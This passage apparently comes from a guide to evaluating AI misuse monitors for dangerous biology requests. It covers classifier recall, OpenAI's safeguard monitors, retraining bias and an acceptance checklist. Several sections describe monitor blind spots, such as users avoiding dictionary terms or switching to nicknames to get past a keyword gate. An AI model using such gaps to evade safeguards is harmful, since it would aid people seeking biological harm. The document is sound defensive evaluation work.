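Multiplying the two recalls gives 80%, but this doesn't measure the recall of the whole system. The 96% is the share of all biology content that the topic classifier detects, and dangerous requests may be easier or harder to recognise as biology than ordinary ones. For instance, a question about a purification step that mentions only common equipment might not look like biology. Also, if a model supplied the labels, as "synthetic" suggests, the test can't count biology content that both this model and the classifier missed.

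The 83.8% probably understates how well the reasoning model handles everyday cases, because the test set includes borderline questions and successful attacks that an earlier version had missed. Adding known misses to a test set is good practice, but it can't reveal kinds of request that nobody has discovered. A fair test of the whole system would need one expert-labelled set of dangerous requests that had passed through both monitors.

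OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the ChatGPT agent results. The company used the same monitors for its new reasoning models and did not test the monitors further. But this was also the first time it had offered a model it treated as highly capable in biology through its API, and requests from other companies' software may differ from those in ChatGPT. Recall measured on one product's traffic may not carry over to another's.

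The design has since changed. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the GPT-5.6 models of 2026 use a fast classifier that scans every conversation for information about biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Two of the models, Sol and Terra, also have a classifier that reads their internal activations while they write and can pause a doubtful answer until a separate reasoning model has checked it. OpenAI called these safeguards its most comprehensive so far and kept them for an updated release in August 2026. In September, it reported stronger cyber safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, which it had judged to have reached its Critical level of cyber capability. The recall figures from 2025 describe the earlier pair of monitors and shouldn't be applied to these later systems.

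An activation classifier could catch some requests that look harmless, because it runs while the model writes its answer. Whether it does depends on how independent its mistakes are from those of the classifier that reads the conversation.

#### Repeated attempts by one user

OpenAI expects people who want to cause severe biological harm to keep probing its models for weeks or months, which gives the monitors several chances to catch them. If each harmful request had an independent 57% chance of being caught, a user who made five would get all five past the system only about 1.5% of the time. But a user who never types a listed name will get past a dictionary gate every time. The developer should estimate recall by user as well as by request, and look for users whose requests all get past the system for the same reason.

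Companies also look for misses without relying on their own monitors. OpenAI invited outside researchers to report ways around the safeguards and watched for them on social media. Before the launch of ChatGPT agent, the UK AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked across many requests, and OpenAI fixed them. These methods can reveal a blind spot quickly, but the number of attacks that skilled testers find is a poor measure of the share of ordinary harmful requests that get through.

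### Retraining on flagged traffic

When people review the requests that a live system flags, they produce new labels that the developer can use to retrain the classifier. With a dictionary gate, all these labels belong to requests that contain a listed term, so the classifier gets better at judging those requests but gets no examples of the harmful requests that the gate missed. If the developer also adds unflagged requests to the training data as harmless, each round of retraining reinforces the error of treating the 400 missed requests as acceptable.

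The results can look good while the system gets worse. Suppose that half of the users whose harmful requests contained a listed name switch to a new nickname:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests that match | 600 | 300 |
| Harmful requests caught | 570 | 285 |
| Classifier's recall on reviewed matches | 95% | 95% |
| True recall of the system | 57% | 28.5% |

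The system is missing more misuse, but the developer could easily conclude that misuse has fallen, because the classifier is as accurate as before and finds half as many harmful requests.

To avoid this, the developer should regularly review some traffic that the system did not flag. For every million requests, the score-based sample of 2,000 would provide about 42 harmful examples without a listed term. It would also give every unmatched request a known chance of being labeled, which the methods that correct for propensity need. The developer must record each request's selection probability when sampling, since it may be impossible to reconstruct after the classifier has changed.

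A find from the low band represents 950 requests, and giving it that much weight in training could make the classifier fit the details of one unusual question. The developer can cap the weight for training and use the full weight to estimate misses. The developer should also keep some finds out of training and use them only for testing.

### Acceptance checklist

Before launch, the operator should decide how many missed requests are acceptable and compare that number with the upper limit of the estimate. If the operator of the invented service will accept 200 misses in a million requests, the dictionary gate fails without any further testing, because it lets 400 through by itself. The operator can check the evidence for other designs like this:

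| What to check | Accept the evidence if |
|---|---|
| Test labels | Competent people judged the requests without seeing the dictionary's or the classifier's verdicts |
| Source of harmful test requests | Nobody used the dictionary to find them, and they include paraphrases, misspellings and descriptions without names |
| Sample of unflagged requests | The developer reports the sample size, the number of finds and the 95% upper limit, as well as any average score |
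| Weights | Every unflagged request had a known chance of selection greater than zero |
| Consistency of judgements | A second person checked every find, and repeated judgements reach an alpha of at least 0.80 |
| Capture-recapture estimate | Both detectors ran on all the traffic, and there are separate estimates for requests that name an agent and those that describe one |
| Recall of the whole system | One set of harmful requests went through every stage in order |
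| False alarms | The developer measured them on ordinary traffic at the thresholds that the service will use |
| Changes after launch | The developer repeats the tests when the model, the product or the users' vocabulary changes |
| Retraining | New training data includes reviewed requests that the system did not flag, and the final test set stays separate |
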